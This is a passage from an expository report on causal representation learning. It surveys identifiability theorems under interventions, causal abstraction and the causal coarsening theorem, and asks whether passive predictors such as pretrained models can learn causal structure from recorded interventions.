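where M is an invertible matrix and c a fixed vector. Mathematicians call this an *affine* ambiguity. It excludes the curved distortions that Darmois's construction allows, but the estimated variables may still be arbitrary blends of the true ones.

Interventions can undo the blending. Take the lamp from the last section, with position z₁ and brightness z₂, and suppose somebody fixes the brightness while the position continues to vary. The learner looks for a coordinate of its representation that stays constant throughout the new images. By the affine result, any candidate has the form

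ẑ = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + c.

When z₂ is constant and z₁ varies, ẑ can be constant only if a₁ = 0, so the candidate is brightness, up to scale and shift. One such do-intervention on each latent variable identifies them all up to order, scale and shift. The learner doesn't need to know which variable each intervention fixes or at what value.

Ahuja and colleagues point out that this theorem also applies without intervention, when somebody selects ordinary images that share a background colour. The proof requires only that one latent variable stay constant while the others vary in every direction, which selection can achieve as well as intervention can. But selection cannot show which way the causal arrows run, because picking out days with low barometer readings is different from holding the needle down. The theorem thus gives the learner the right variables, but the learner needs real interventions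 or further assumptions to find out how they affect one another.

Imperfect interventions help if they make a variable's range independent of its causes. Ahuja and colleagues imagine two balls in a box, where the position of the first limits where the second can be. An intervention only has to weaken the first ball's influence enough that the second can turn up anywhere in the box, even if some places remain more likely than others. The possible pairs of positions then form a rectangle, a property called *independent support*. A learner that looks for coordinates with this property can separate the latent variables into blocks. It may still mix variables within a block, but not between blocks.

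In some worlds, the latent variables have independent support without any intervention. Ahuja and colleagues prove that observation alone identifies the variables up to order, scale and shift if every pair has independent support and each variable has a bounded range, even if the variables are correlated. This extends the test that distinguished a square from a diamond in the last section, since only the outline of the distribution matters. In such a world, intervening would not help a learner identify the variables any further.

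In simulations with polynomial mixing and causally related latent variables whose ranges were not independent, the method for observational data reached average correlations of only 0.59 to 0.73 with the true variables. One do-intervention on each variable raised these correlations to between 0.95 and 1.00. When the latent variables were independent and uniform, observation alone reached 0.91 to 0.99.

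For images of two balls, where the mixing map is not a polynomial, the average correlation was only 0.33 to 0.43 with one do-intervention per variable. It rose to between 0.81 and 0.88 with nine interventions per variable, each fixing the variable at a different value. This agrees with another of the paper's theorems, which gives approximate recovery under a general smooth mixing map if there are enough different do-interventions on each variable.

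### Mixing maps of any smooth, invertible form

Perfect interventions that leave a variable random can identify it exactly under such a map. The idea is to compare two regimes that have different perfect interventions on the same variable. Suppose brightness follows N(0, 1) in the first regime and N(1, 1) in the second, while everything else stays the same. Consider how likely a particular image is in each regime. The mixing map stretches and squeezes the space of images, but it does so identically in both regimes, so its effect cancels when we take the ratio. The factors for the other latent variables cancel too. What remains is

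exp(−z₂²/2) / exp(−(z₂ − 1)²/2) = exp(1/2 − z₂).

The logarithm of the ratio is 1/2 − z₂, so it determines the brightness whatever the camera does. The learner could estimate this logarithm by training a classifier to guess which regime an image came from.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that one such pair of interventions on each latent variable identifies all the variables and their causal graph. The learner must know which regimes form a pair but need not know which variable each pair targets. In each pair, the ratio of the two densities must always rise or always fall as the variable increases. If the ratio stayed constant over some range, the learner could not distinguish values in that range by comparing the densities.

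The proof needs pairs of interventions because a variable's factor in ordinary data depends on its causes, so the ratio would too. For two latent variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues show that ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each variable suffice, provided the original and altered mechanisms do not match in a finely tuned way that would let the learner swap the two targets. With three variables and a single intervention on each, they recovered the variables approximately when they gave the learner the causal order. This suggests that pairs may not always be necessary in practice.

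Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, show that the learner doesn't need to know which regimes form a pair, provided it also has ordinary data. If two regimes differ in only one latent variable's mechanism, and both interventions are perfect, only one coordinate of the latent score function changes between them. Their algorithm therefore searches for the representation in which the scores change in as few coordinates as possible.

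The order and scales of the variables would remain ambiguous even with further interventions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that for any intervention on the true variables, an intervention on the same number of reordered and rescaled variables produces the same observations. Reordering and rescaling don't change the strengths of the causal influences if we measure them in terms of information, so the learner can still compare those strengths.

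### What "narrower" means

Let M be the set of models a learner will consider. E_obs contains the models in M that fit the ordinary data, and E_int contains those that can also fit the data from each new regime by applying a permitted intervention. Every model in E_int is also in E_obs, so adding interventional data can never enlarge the set of fitting models. The theorems show that the set often shrinks, and by how much. The first premise of the argument is therefore true in the sense that interventions narrow the set relative to observation under the same modelling assumptions.

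Identifying the latent variables depends as much on which interventions are permitted as on the data. In the lamp example, the rotated coordinates (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 both become z₁/√2 when somebody fixes the brightness, z₂, at zero. A learner that uses these coordinates can still account for the new images by supposing that the intervention changed two variables at once and tied them together. The true model needs a change to only one variable. The theorem rules out the rotated model because it assumes that each regime changes a single latent variable. If regimes could differ in arbitrary ways, every invertible relabelling of the latent variables would fit every regime.

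It would also be a mistake to compare an intervention theorem with weak assumptions to an observation theorem with strong ones. In the table below, for example, observation under independent support leaves less undetermined than soft interventions under a linear map with arbitrary mechanisms. "One per variable" means one intervention on each latent variable, each in its own regime.

| Data | Mixing map | Other main conditions | What remains undetermined | Source |
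|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Linear | Linear mechanisms | Whether there are any arrows, and how the variables blend | Squires and colleagues |
| Observation | Polynomial | The latent variables' values fill a region | Any invertible linear blend, plus a shift | Ahuja and colleagues |
| Observation | Polynomial | Independent, bounded support | Order, scale and shift | Ahuja and colleagues |
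| Observation and soft interventions, one per variable | Linear | Any mechanisms | Blends of each variable with its ancestors; which ancestors are direct causes | *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* |
| Observation and soft interventions, one per variable | Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear mechanisms | Blends of each variable with those that surround it | *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* |
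| Observation and perfect interventions, one per variable | Linear | Any mechanisms | Order and scale | *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* |
| Observation and imperfect interventions | Polynomial | The intervention frees the variable's range from its causes | Blends within blocks | Ahuja and colleagues |
| Observation and do-interventions, one per variable | Polynomial | The other variables keep varying in every direction | Order, scale and shift | Ahuja and colleagues |
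| Two perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | Any smooth, invertible map | No independences beyond those the graph implies | Order and any smooth rescaling | von Kügelgen and colleagues |
| Observation and two perfect interventions per variable, pairs unknown | Any smooth, invertible map | The three versions of each mechanism differ enough | Order and any smooth rescaling | Varıcı and colleagues |

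The main intervention theorems share most of the following assumptions:

- All regimes have the same mixing map. An intervention may move the lamp, but it may not change the camera.
- The mixing map loses no information, so each observation comes from only one setting of the latent variables. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) relaxes this for linear maps. It shows that perfect interventions still suffice when there are more latent variables than observed ones, provided the noise is not Gaussian.
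- Each intervention changes the mechanism of one latent variable. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, as well as Lee and colleagues, allow several at once.
- Every latent variable that the learner is to identify is the target of some intervention.
- The intervention changes the mechanism enough to leave a distinctive trace. A soft intervention that alters only the noise may not.
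- The causal arrows form no loops, and the noise terms are independent, so no further hidden variable affects two of the latent variables. Ahuja and colleagues do not need this to identify the variables.
- The data come sorted by regime. The learner may not know what somebody changed, but it knows which records belong together.
- The learner knows the exact distribution in each regime, as if it had unlimited data, and finds a model that fits all of them perfectly.

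## Groupings made for prediction and groupings made for control

The theorems on interventions are about recovering every latent variable, which is more than people usually need. A causal abstraction groups many detailed states of a system into a few coarse ones. Some groupings are good for prediction but useless for deciding what to do, so a learner that groups for prediction might learn different concepts from one that groups for control.

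### When a summary is a causal abstraction

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, compare a detailed causal model of a system with a coarse one. A function τ turns each detailed state into a coarse state. For a gas, τ could turn the motions of all the molecules into a temperature and a pressure. Another function, ω, matches each intervention on the detailed model with an intervention on the coarse one. It could match what a burner does to the molecules with "raise the temperature to 80 degrees". The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

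τ(detailed distribution under i) = coarse distribution under ω(i).

Intervening and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening. For example, a physicist should get the same temperature and pressure whether she works out how a burner changes the motion of every molecule in a gas or reasons about temperature and pressure from the start. Rubenstein and colleagues also require every coarse intervention to match at least one detailed intervention, so that someone could carry it out. If one detailed intervention adds to another, their coarse counterparts must be related in the same way.

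A summary used only for prediction has to meet a much weaker requirement. Its coarse model needs to be right under only one of the allowed interventions, which is leaving the system alone.

Total cholesterol predicts heart disease but is not a causal abstraction. Researchers once gave patients diets that raised or lowered it, and some found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease while others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues trace the conflict to the two kinds of cholesterol in the total, LDL and HDL. *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference* (Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the same example and describes LDL as raising the risk of heart disease and HDL as lowering it.

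Suppose a patient's risk score is LDL − HDL plus noise, and LDL and HDL vary independently with variances 4 and 1. Among untreated patients, the score is on average (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6 higher for each extra unit of total cholesterol (LDL + HDL), so the total is a useful predictor. But a diet that adds one unit of LDL raises the score by 1, and a diet that adds one unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Both diets raise total cholesterol by one unit, so no single prediction about that coarse intervention is right for both.

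Adding or averaging variables works when they act alike. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, a group of causes and a group of effects can each be replaced by its average if every cause has the same total effect on the group of effects and the allowed interventions set whole groups at once.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) argues that exact transformations are too permissive. One reason is that probabilities can hide differences that matter. For example, a drug that cures half of all patients and harms the other half may have the same recovery rate as a placebo, but few doctors would treat the two as equivalent. Another is that a modeller can choose ω separately from τ, and a convenient choice may hide differences between interventions. In Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions, τ determines ω. They expect the most useful version to be *constructive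 abstraction*, which sorts the detailed variables into separate groups and computes each coarse variable from one group. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses this definition to compare the inner workings of a network with a simpler causal model.

Kroeger and colleagues state a related requirement, the *abstract invariance condition*. Two detailed states may share a coarse value only if they have the same coarse consequences, whatever values the noise takes. A learner that knows nothing about the mechanism can be sure of meeting this condition only by keeping every state separate. For instance, grouping a picture of a cat with the same picture turned on its side is right if the outcome depends on whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but wrong if it depends on whether the animal is lying down.

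A summary that fails the condition can still support some causal conclusions, and *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) shows how to work out which ones. Kroeger and colleagues explain that this approach treats an ambiguous instruction such as "raise total cholesterol" as a soft intervention on the details, so it needs an assumption about which mixture of LDL and HDL the instruction would produce.

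All these definitions depend on the set of allowed interventions, which Beckers and Halpern suggest could be the ones "under our control". They describe 99 voters in three groups of 33, where members of the same group respond identically to two campaign advertisements. If the campaign can only choose which advertisements to run, a coarse model needs only the number of votes from each group. If the campaign could also bribe a single voter, the coarse model would have no matching intervention, because fixing one vote doesn't fix the group's total.

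The same is true of cholesterol. Suppose one doctor's only treatment changes LDL and another's only treatment changes HDL. Total cholesterol is a good causal variable for both doctors, but each unit increase raises the risk score by 1 under the first doctor's treatment and lowers it by 1 under the second's. Each doctor's coarse model therefore correctly predicts the effect of that doctor's own treatment but incorrectly predicts the effect of the other's.

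### Images with two kinds of bar

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) compares the groupings needed for prediction and control of the same outcome. A computer generates black-and-white images by tossing two hidden coins. If the first lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar, and if the second lands heads, it contains a horizontal bar. The other pixels are random. A person looks at each image and may then press a button. A horizontal bar makes pressing more likely. The vertical bar has no effect on pressing, but the first coin also affects the person directly. For example, heads might trigger a tone that the person hears and the learner does not.

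Suppose the probability of pressing is 0.1, plus 0.5 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.3 if the first coin landed heads. In the log, whenever the image has a vertical bar, the first coin landed heads. If an experimenter paints the image instead, the coin is equally likely to be heads or tails whatever the image contains, so it adds 0.15 to the probability on average.

| Bars in the image | Probability of pressing, image from the log | Probability of pressing, image painted by an experimenter |
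|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Chalupka and colleagues put two images in the same *observational class* if they give the same prediction, and in the same *causal class* if painting them has the same effect. This example has four observational classes, and each of the two causal classes combines two of them. Both bars help predict the button, but only the horizontal one is needed to control it.

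### The causal coarsening theorem

The *causal coarsening theorem* says that this pattern is almost universal. For almost every distribution of the kind in the example, each causal class consists of whole observational classes. Predictive classes may subdivide causal ones, but they don't cut across them. The theorem assumes that:

- The behaviour comes after the image, and the image contains no record of it.
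- The images, the behaviour and the hidden variables each take finitely many values. The hidden variables may affect both the image and the behaviour.
- An experimenter can replace any image with any other without changing the hidden variables.

As in the causal hierarchy theorem, "almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero. The bars example becomes an exception if the horizontal bar and the first coin each add 0.4. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar then give the same prediction, 0.5, but painting them gives 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. An agent that wanted to control the button would have to separate these images, which a predictor would group together.

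The proof shows why such ties are rare. Write T for the behaviour, i for an image and h for a state of the hidden variables. The effect of painting image i and the prediction from seeing it are

effect = Σ P(T | i, h) P(h), prediction = Σ P(T | i, h) P(h | i),

where both sums run over h. First fix how the behaviour responds to images and hidden states, and how common each hidden state is. This determines all the effects. The predictions also depend on how often each hidden state produces each image, which is still free to vary. If two images have different effects, their predictions are equal only when these frequencies satisfy a certain polynomial equation.

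That equation cannot hold for all frequencies. If it did, it would hold when both images arise only from a single hidden state, and the behaviour would then respond equally to both images in that state. The same would be true of every hidden state, so the two effects would be equal after all. The solutions of a polynomial equation that sometimes fails have measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions for all pairs together also have measure zero.

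Chalupka and colleagues also state a stronger form of the theorem, for the distributions that share a given set of observational classes, but it does not hold in general. Suppose there are only two images and one fair hidden coin. Heads produces image A 80 per cent of the time and image B otherwise, and tails does the reverse. After image A, the person presses with probability 0.5 whatever the coin shows. After image B, the probability is 0.9 with heads and 0.4 with tails. The prediction for B is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as for A, but painting B gives 0.65. Worlds with such a tie are rare, but in most of them painting A and painting B have different effects.

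So a learner that finds thousands of images with the same prediction needs some further reason to expect them to have the same effect. In the example with the bars, a good reason is that the images in a class share the same bars, and their other pixels are unrelated to the coins and don't affect the person. The theorem then applies to the four patterns of bars instead of to individual images. A learner that considers shared features likely, and exact coincidences very unlikely, could reasonably explain large classes by shared features.

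### What experiments add to a good predictor

The log alone doesn't show which observational classes to merge. At least four worlds produce the predictions 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9:

- Only the horizontal bar affects the person, as above, so there are two causal classes.
- Only the vertical bar does, and the second coin affects the person directly. There are again two causal classes, but they divide the images by the vertical bar.
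- Both bars do, so there are four causal classes.
- Neither bar does, and both coins affect the person directly. Every painted image then gives 0.5, so there is one causal class.

The theorem shows that observational data are enough to learn a set of distinctions that includes every one the agent needs. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) overstates this result when it summarises the theorem as a proof that such data are enough to learn the causal grouping, because the causal classes combine the same observational classes differently in each of the four worlds.

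An experimenter can find out which distinctions to drop by painting one image from each observational class and measuring how often the person presses the button. That takes four experiments here, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images even at ten by ten pixels. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the method to complicated behaviours and groups effects as well as causes.

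The advantage of acting therefore looks different here than in the theorems on latent variables. The agent's concept, "has a horizontal bar", is a function of the predictor's concepts, so a good predictor already makes the distinctions needed to define it. But the predictor's groupings don't show that the vertical bar is irrelevant to control, and its probabilities are wrong estimates of the effects. The estimates can be wrong even when the two groupings are identical. Chalupka and colleagues give an example with only two images, one black and one white, that differ in both prediction and effect. The groupings match, but a hidden common cause makes the predictions differ from the effects.

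Besides merging classes, experiments reduced the errors of a small neural network that Chalupka and colleagues trained on images of this kind. They gave every image in the log a causal label by the method above, then used the network to find the smallest change to an image that should add or remove its effect on the behaviour. When they tested the altered images, almost 40 per cent of the changes failed. They added the results to the training data and repeated the process, and after 20 rounds about 6 per cent failed. The labels had been correct from the start, but the network had learned them from a limited sample and made mistakes on images unlike those in the log.

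Assumptions can sometimes replace experiments here too. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) starts with the causal graph of a detailed linear system and a few of the coarse variables, such as a treatment and an outcome, and works out a complete coarse model without interventional data. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* doesn't need an expert to propose the coarse variables. It shows that if the detailed causal graph has low rank, which roughly means that a few intermediate quantities can carry all its influences, the observations give rise to latent variables that form a causal abstraction. Passive learners can use these methods if the assumptions about the graph are true.

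### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem is about predicting and controlling the same outcome. A network that predicts whether a photograph will be popular need not make the distinctions required to control whether the photograph frightens children.

The log also provides no useful information about images that never appear in it. If vertical and horizontal bars always appeared together, the log would give no basis for a prediction about an image with only one of them. An experimenter could paint such an image and discover a distinction that the predictor had never needed. This is the clearest way an agent could gain a new concept by acting, rather than drop an old one.

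The theorem's assumptions don't always hold. If people's behaviour affects what appears in later images, a feature may predict the behaviour because the behaviour caused it. If the experimenter can't create an image without also disturbing the hidden variables, the measured effects will be wrong. The requirement that images take finitely many values is less serious, because *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins.

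The theorem also covers only causes that the learner can see and change directly, not the recovery of latent variables or the arrows between them. For example, photographs of a barometer fall into many observational classes, since different readings predict different chances of a storm. But altering the photographs never affects the weather, so they form a single causal class. A learner that discovers this has correctly ruled out the reading as a way to control storms, but it hasn't learned how air pressure affects them.

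### How available interventions determine what an agent can separate

The theorems in the last section mostly require a separate intervention on each variable. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) studies what a learner can still recover about latent variables behind an unknown mixing map when the available interventions each change several variables at once and leave some variables alone.

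The learner receives pairs of observations from before and after a perfect intervention on a randomly chosen set of latent variables, without being told which set. Everything the intervention doesn't affect stays exactly the same within a pair. The mixing map must be smooth and invertible, the latent variables must have smooth enough distributions, and the causal graph must account for every conditional independence among them.

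Consider a stage lamp whose position, brightness and colour don't affect one another. Two robots watch it through the same kind of camera, but have different levers:

- **Robot A** has a lever that gives the position and brightness new random values.
- **Robot B** has a lever that gives the brightness and colour new random values.

In robot A's pairs of images, only the colour stays the same, so robot A can separate colour from everything else by looking for what stays constant, as with the lamp's fixed brightness in the last section. But it cannot separate position from brightness, because the two always change together and any smooth, invertible blend of them would fit the pairs equally well. By the same reasoning, robot B can separate position from everything else but cannot separate brightness from colour.

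| Data | Blocks that the learner can separate |
|---|---|
| Robot A's pairs | {position, brightness}, {colour} |
| Robot B's pairs | {position}, {brightness, colour} |
| Both robots' pairs | {position}, {brightness}, {colour} |

If the robots share their data, they can separate all three variables, although neither lever changes brightness alone. Colour is the variable that robot A's lever doesn't change, position is the one that robot B's lever doesn't change, and brightness is the one that both levers change. Li and colleagues note the perhaps surprising result that an agent need not intervene on a variable to isolate it.

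The general rule also covers latent variables that affect one another. An intervention can change its targets and everything downstream of them. Two latent variables belong to the same block if every available intervention can change both or neither. The learner can recover these blocks and the arrows between them. One block has an arrow to another if any of its members directly affects a member of the other. Li and colleagues prove that these arrows never form a loop.

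What an agent can learn therefore depends on where in the causal order it can intervene. In the chain A → B → C, an agent that can intervene only on C doesn't change A or B, so it recovers two blocks, {A, B} → {C}. An agent that can intervene only on A may change all three variables, so it recovers a single block. A further theorem shows that if A is a single number, this second agent can also recover A, though not A's causal relation to the rest. It can do so because A's new value after the intervention is independent of everything that came before, while B and C still depend partly on their old noise.

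These blocks are coarse in a different sense from total cholesterol. Total cholesterol omits the separate amounts of LDL and HDL, whereas a block keeps all the information about its members but doesn't specify how to divide that information into variables. Robot A can predict what its own lever does, but it can't work out what would happen if somebody changed the brightness without moving the lamp.

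The paired data are a strong requirement because each pair must show the same situation with and without an intervention. Li and colleagues suggest that successive moments in a recording could serve as pairs. They demonstrate a way of learning the blocks only on a toy problem, and do not claim that it would scale. The theorem also does not require the learner to pull any levers. A passive learner that received both robots' images would recover a finer model than either robot could alone.

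### Whether the abstractions belong to the world or to the agent

Joshi and colleagues conclude from cases like these that what anyone can discover about a system depends on the interactions available to them. They express this with the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an *affordance*, something that an environment makes possible for a particular creature. In their example from language models, a method that compares pairs of texts can identify the concepts that vary between them, but if sentiment and topic always change together, it can't identify either one separately. Identifiability, in their view, concerns what can be recovered from the evidence, not "what entities exist".

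A realist about causal structure can accept all of this and still deny that the structure depends on the agent. One of Joshi and colleagues' two iron filings was magnetised before anybody brought a magnet near it, and the lamp has a brightness whether or not a robot can change it separately. The robots' models also don't contradict each other. Each determines something that the other doesn't, and together they give the three true variables, as the realist would expect if both were partial views of one world.

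The realist does have to reject Li and colleagues' suggestion that the abstraction an agent can identify is in some ways the "real" ground truth, because it is the simplest model that accounts for the data. If that were right, position and brightness would really be one variable for robot A and two for robot B, and combining their records would change the truth about the lamp. It is more natural to say that combining the records changes what the robots know.

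Coarse variables are harder for the realist. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes a system of four quantities in which X₁ sets Y₁ and Y₂ sets X₂:

Y₁ = X₁ and X₂ = Y₂.

Let X be the average of X₁ and X₂, and Y the average of Y₁ and Y₂. An agent that can change only X₁ and Y₁ finds that raising X raises Y by the same amount, while raising Y doesn't change X, so it concludes that X causes Y. An agent that can change only X₂ and Y₂ finds the reverse and concludes that Y causes X. Combining their records wouldn't show that one of them was right.

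The realist can answer that the four detailed equations are the same for both agents, and that the averages fail Rubenstein and colleagues' condition once all four interventions are allowed. X and Y would then not be genuine causal variables. This answer is consistent, but it may require giving up many ordinary concepts. *Phenomenological Causality* argues that everyday causal talk is often about coarse variables whose effects depend heavily on how somebody changes them, so it is hard to find any consistency condition they satisfy. A realist who relaxes the condition to keep these concepts has to say which interventions count.

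## Passive learners whose data record interventions

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, imagined intelligent trees that watch the world and talk to one another but cannot intervene in it. He thought they could have some concept of cause and could discover that causes come before their effects. To show this, he described a world that runs backwards. A sapling shrinks to a pip, an apple forms around the pip, and the apple rolls along the ground, jumps into the air and attaches itself to a bough. Trees in that world could not explain why the apple started rolling by what came before, so they would explain events by what came afterwards. Trees in our world would learn, just by watching, that they can explain events by what came before.

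Dummett nevertheless believed that people could arrive at causal beliefs only by starting from the effects of their own voluntary actions. Price, in *The practical arrow*, takes him to mean that a mere observer could have a thin notion of causation, but the full notion depends on agency. In Price's own example, angels sit on the shoulders of people in Berlin and predict what they will do. An angel can ask what will happen if its human walks across a beach. But it has no preferences and makes no decisions, so it would lack the sense of controlling the future.

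An observer that never acts can have the same information about an intervention as the agent who carries it out. Dummett imagined an intelligent tree that can observe but not act. Suppose a gardener tosses a coin to decide which of the saplings around it to water. The tree can compare the watered saplings with the others as well as the gardener can. The argument's second premise, that pretrained predictors have only observational data, overlooks the possibility that their data record other agents' interventions.

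### What the record must contain

The theorems on interventions depend only on the distribution in each regime and on the learner's assumptions. Two learners with the same records and the same assumptions therefore have the same equivalence class, even if one ran every experiment and the other only read the records.

The theorems also assume that the learner knows which records belong together, which matters in the barometer example. Suppose air pressure is low on one day in five, and the barometer always shows it correctly unless somebody interferes. Storms come on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and 10 per cent of the others, or 24 per cent of all days. A log covers 1,000 ordinary days and another 1,000 on which somebody held the needle down.

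| Days in the log | Days with a low reading | Storms on those days | Share with storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Needle held down | 1,000 | 240 | 24% |
| Both, without labels | 1,200 | 400 | 33% |

A learner with the first two rows can see that forcing the reading down does not change how often storms occur. A learner with only the third row sees storms on 33 per cent of low-reading days and 10 per cent of high-reading days, which would also be consistent with the reading having a modest effect on the weather. Learners can sometimes manage without labels, however. Lampinen and colleagues cite a deep learning system that inferred causal relations from data containing unlabelled interventions.

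Writers often identify the interventions they describe. A programmer who writes "I removed this line and the crashes stopped" has recorded a change and its result, and the internet contains many such records. These records can mislead if the programmer's reasons for acting also affected the outcome, for example if she removes lines only when the server is already recovering.

Reports of experiments usually give the conclusion instead of the data. A trial with 10,000 patients may reach a language model as one sentence stating that the drug lowered blood pressure. The model can learn the effect from that sentence without making the inference that the researchers made. This is an efficient way to learn, but it depends on the report being true.

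*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) relies on this kind of knowledge. It trains a small language model to propose four interventions at a time on a simulated system. The paper argues that a human experimenter already knows from reading how the effects of an intervention tend to spread, and that a pretrained language model is the closest available substitute. A network that starts from random weights would have to learn this from its own experiments. The paper describes the pretraining text as largely about causal claims, which seems exaggerated, but the argument only requires the text to contain many such claims.

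### Changes that nobody planned

Mechanisms also change without anyone experimenting. A new law alters how firms set wages, and a drought alters how a river responds to rain. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ask what a learner can recover from such changes when the mixing map may be any smooth, invertible function. They allow the mechanism behind every latent variable to differ between environments, but no variable has to be cut off from its causes. They call the data observational, though in this report's terms the changes are soft interventions that nobody performed deliberately.

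Their theorem is about the *Markov network*, which joins two latent variables with an undirected line if they remain dependent once all the others are known. For the chain A → B → C, the network is A – B – C.

The proof gets one equation from each environment. Suppose the learner has a model that fits every environment, and that two of its variables, ẑₖ and ẑₗ, have no line between them. The mixed second derivative of the log-density with respect to ẑₖ and ẑₗ is then zero in every environment. Written in terms of the true variables, this derivative is a sum. All but one of its terms are a derivative of the true log-density, which varies between environments, multiplied by an unknown coefficient, which does not vary and describes how the estimated variables relate to the true ones. The remaining term describes how the change of variables stretches space. It is the same in every environment,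 so subtracting one environment's equation from the others removes it.

Each of the n true variables contributes two unknown coefficients, and each of the m lines contributes one. With 2n + m + 1 environments that differ enough, the equations force every coefficient to be zero. In particular, for every true variable zᵢ,

(∂zᵢ/∂ẑₖ)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑₗ) = 0,

so at any given point zᵢ depends on at most one of the two estimated variables. Which one it is could still differ from point to point. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues have the learner choose the model with the fewest lines among those that fit.

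The learner then recovers the Markov network. Each estimated variable is a function of one true variable and possibly some of its neighbours. A neighbour can be mixed in only if it is joined to all of that variable's other neighbours. In the chain, A and C are not joined, so neither can be mixed into the estimate of B, and the learner recovers B up to a change of scale. B is the only neighbour of A and the only neighbour of C, so the estimates of A and C may each contain some B.

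The chain requires 2 × 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 environments. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that six regimes, in known pairs of perfect interventions, are enough to recover all three variables and the directions of the arrows. Unplanned changes give less information, so the learner needs more of them. But they require no experiments, and they can show whether the graph has any arrows, which data from a single regime cannot. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the true graph contains any arrows, under their assumptions no model with independent latent variables can fit all the environments. A passive learner can therefore discover that its latent variables are related, provided it knows which environment each observation came from.

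### Knowing what stayed the same

Several theorems on interventions do not require interventions. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that 30 existing results are special cases of one theorem. The learner knows that certain groups of observations share some property of some latent variables. For example, a variable may have the same value in both images of a pair, or the same distribution in two large collections of images. The learner looks for a representation that keeps all the information about those variables and preserves the shared property. This separates those variables from the rest, though it may leave them mixed with one another.

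To test whether the causal part mattered, Yao and colleagues invented a non-causal operation called a "nintervention". In a simulated chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, they gave z₂ fresh random values but kept z₃ dependent on the old ones. No intervention on z₂ could do this, because a real change to z₂ would also affect z₃. The operation left the separate distributions of z₁ and z₃ unchanged, and the researchers trained a network to find a representation with that property. The learned representation explained about 86 per cent of the variance in z₁ and 87 per cent in z₃, but only 6.5 per cent in z₂.

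Yao and colleagues also applied the principle to videos of ants from an experiment testing whether a chemical changes how often ants groom one another. A network labelled each frame as grooming or not, and the chemical's effect was estimated from the labels. With ordinary training, the bias in one set of tests was on average as large as the effect. They then added a penalty for making more errors on some recordings than on others, and the bias fell to about 20 per cent of the effect. The network learned passively throughout, from data recorded in an experiment.

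Knowing what stayed the same, such as the background colour in the images, helps a learner find the variables but not the causal arrows between them. Yao and colleagues note that finding the arrows requires further causal assumptions. Someone must also specify what stayed the same. Raw text does not come sorted into groups with known common properties, although phrases such as "in the control group" provide some of this information.

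Premise 2 is therefore false as a general statement about pretraining. Pretraining data contain many regimes and combine the work of people with very different tools, so they may separate variables that no single experimenter could, as the pooled records of the two robots with different levers did. A narrower version of the premise is still true. If nobody has recorded an intervention or a known change in a system, a predictor has only observational data about it, and an agent that can act on the system may learn things that the predictor cannot.

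### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

A passive learner might also learn how to investigate systems that are absent from its data. Lampinen and colleagues argue that this is possible in principle. Suppose the data show an expert intervening on every variable in a system and then using the results to reach a goal. A learner that copies these interventions in a new system will gather the information it needs. It can learn to turn that information into a good action from the recorded examples, as it would learn any other skill.

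Their main experiment used systems of five variables, A to E. The causal graph, the strengths of the effects and the amount of noise changed in every episode. The expert intervened once on each variable, setting it to 4 or −4 at random. The environment then named one variable, and the expert chose the intervention that would raise it most. The researchers trained a network to predict the expert's actions from the record of what had happened so far. The network took no actions of its own during training.

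In the training data, D never caused E, directly or indirectly, although the two could be correlated through other variables. This constraint left 1,277 possible graph structures. At test time, the network chose its own actions to raise E in systems where D was the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E. In some of these tests, the best action was to set D.

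The network earned close to the best possible reward. To check that it was not using a shortcut, Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four simpler rules:

- Repeat whichever experimental action produced the highest value of the goal variable.
- Find the action that changed the goal variable most, and reverse its sign if the change was downwards.
- Choose the variable most strongly related to the goal variable, taking each variable separately.
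- Do the same, but control for the other variables.

The first rule fails if the expert tested the best variable with the wrong sign. The second can fail because the systems shrink negative values to a fifth of their size. Suppose, ignoring noise, that E is −1.5 times D before any shrinking. Setting D to 4 gives −6, which shrinks to −1.2, while setting D to −4 gives 6. If setting A to 4 raises E by 2, the rule picks A and misses the much better action of setting D to −4. The network's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these rules.

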